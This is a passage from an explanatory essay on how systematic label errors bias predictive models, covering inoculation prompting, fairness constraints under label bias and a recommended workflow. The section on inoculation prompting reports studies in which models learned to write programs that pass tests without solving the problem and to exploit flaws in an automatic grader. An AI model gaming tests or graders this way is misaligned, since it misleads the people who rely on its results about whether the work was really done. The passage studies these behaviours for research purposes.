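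If the true rate is 20 percent at both hospitals and the second misses half its cases, adversarial training is an improvement. The predictions are too low, but their average is the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital's patients are half as likely to have the disease, the original labels were right, and the network now underestimates the risk at the first hospital and overestimates it at the second. The labels are identical either way, so we cannot tell from them whether adversarial training will help. Randomly assigning cases to raters removes this problem, but not the errors that every rater makes.

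### Asking for the error during training

Developers of language models have tried *inoculation prompting*, which leaves the faulty training examples in place. They add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the statement that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

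Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to faulty demonstrations. They trained models on programs written to pass a given set of tests without solving the problem, and used prompts that asked for such programs. The models then produced fewer of these programs when given ordinary prompts, with little loss of ability. By analogy, a developer who knows that annotators favour flattering answers might add a request for flattery to the training prompts.

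Boeschoten and colleagues used a similar method when they held race constant in predictions. In the linear example, a developer could give the regression an exact measure of *m* during training, then set it to zero for every patient when making predictions. This removes the shared error completely with the screening reading, but with the contaminated severity score, predictions still rise by 0.5 for every unit of *m* because the score contains *m*. A language model may likewise learn an error through cues that the instruction does not cover.

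Inoculation prompting also requires the developer to name the error in advance, and the published tests used behaviours that the researchers already knew about. A later experiment at Anthropic suggests that the instruction can limit the consequences of learning an error without preventing the model from learning it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a model during training that it was acceptable to exploit flaws in its automatic grader, whose mistakes are a kind of systematic label error. The model still learned to exploit the grader, but it no longer went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

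### Fairness constraints on biased labels

Another common precaution is to require that a model treat groups equally, as measured by the recorded labels. One such requirement is sufficiency, which means that the average outcome at any given score is the same in every group. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi show in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that if label error rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies sufficiency on the recorded labels will generally violate it on the true labels.

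The correction formula for yes-or-no labels explains why. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 percent of people with a certain score have a recorded disease. The labels contain no false positives, but they miss 10 percent of the cases in one group and 40 percent in the other. The true rates are then 33 and 50 percent. A developer who enforces equality on the recorded labels requires the model to keep this difference. If the labels missed the same share of cases in both groups, equal recorded rates would also mean equal true rates.

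To correct this, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty measures how much knowing a person's group would still help predict the true label once the score is known, and they calculate it from the recorded labels and each group's error rates. In a test that predicted income bands, the penalty halved the average gap between a group's true rate and the overall rate at the same score, from 0.038 to 0.019. The model's ranking accuracy (AUROC) stayed at 0.80.

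Other results were less encouraging. On data about law students, the smallest gap came from a model with an AUROC of 0.26, which ranked students much worse than chance. The main experiments also used the true error rates and chose each model's settings using clean labels, which developers with biased labels usually lack. With estimated error rates, the penalty still generally made the models fairer, but the gains in accuracy were limited.

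The penalty assumes that label errors depend only on the true outcome and the group. It therefore does not address spurious proxies within a group, such as signs of care-seeking among insured patients.

### An order of work

1. Define the construct, and write down each step that turns it into a label. Note who or what could cause an error at each step, and which features might reveal that cause.
2. Look for a label that avoids the suspected cause, such as a screening test given to everyone or a death record. Accept more random error in exchange for independence.
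3. If no such label covers everyone, collect reference labels for a random sample that includes people whom the usual process misses. Use them to compare models with and without whole groups of suspect features, and to estimate the label's error rates.
4. If reference labels are too expensive, combine several records from different sources, or use published error rates in a measurement model. Vary the assumptions and check which decisions change.
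5. Subtract the error or hide its source only if there is good reason to believe that the source is unrelated to the construct.
6. Apply fairness constraints after correcting the labels, and check them on the reference sample.
7. Once the model is in use, keep collecting reference labels for a random sample of people with low scores, since the ordinary records are least likely to reveal mistakes about them.
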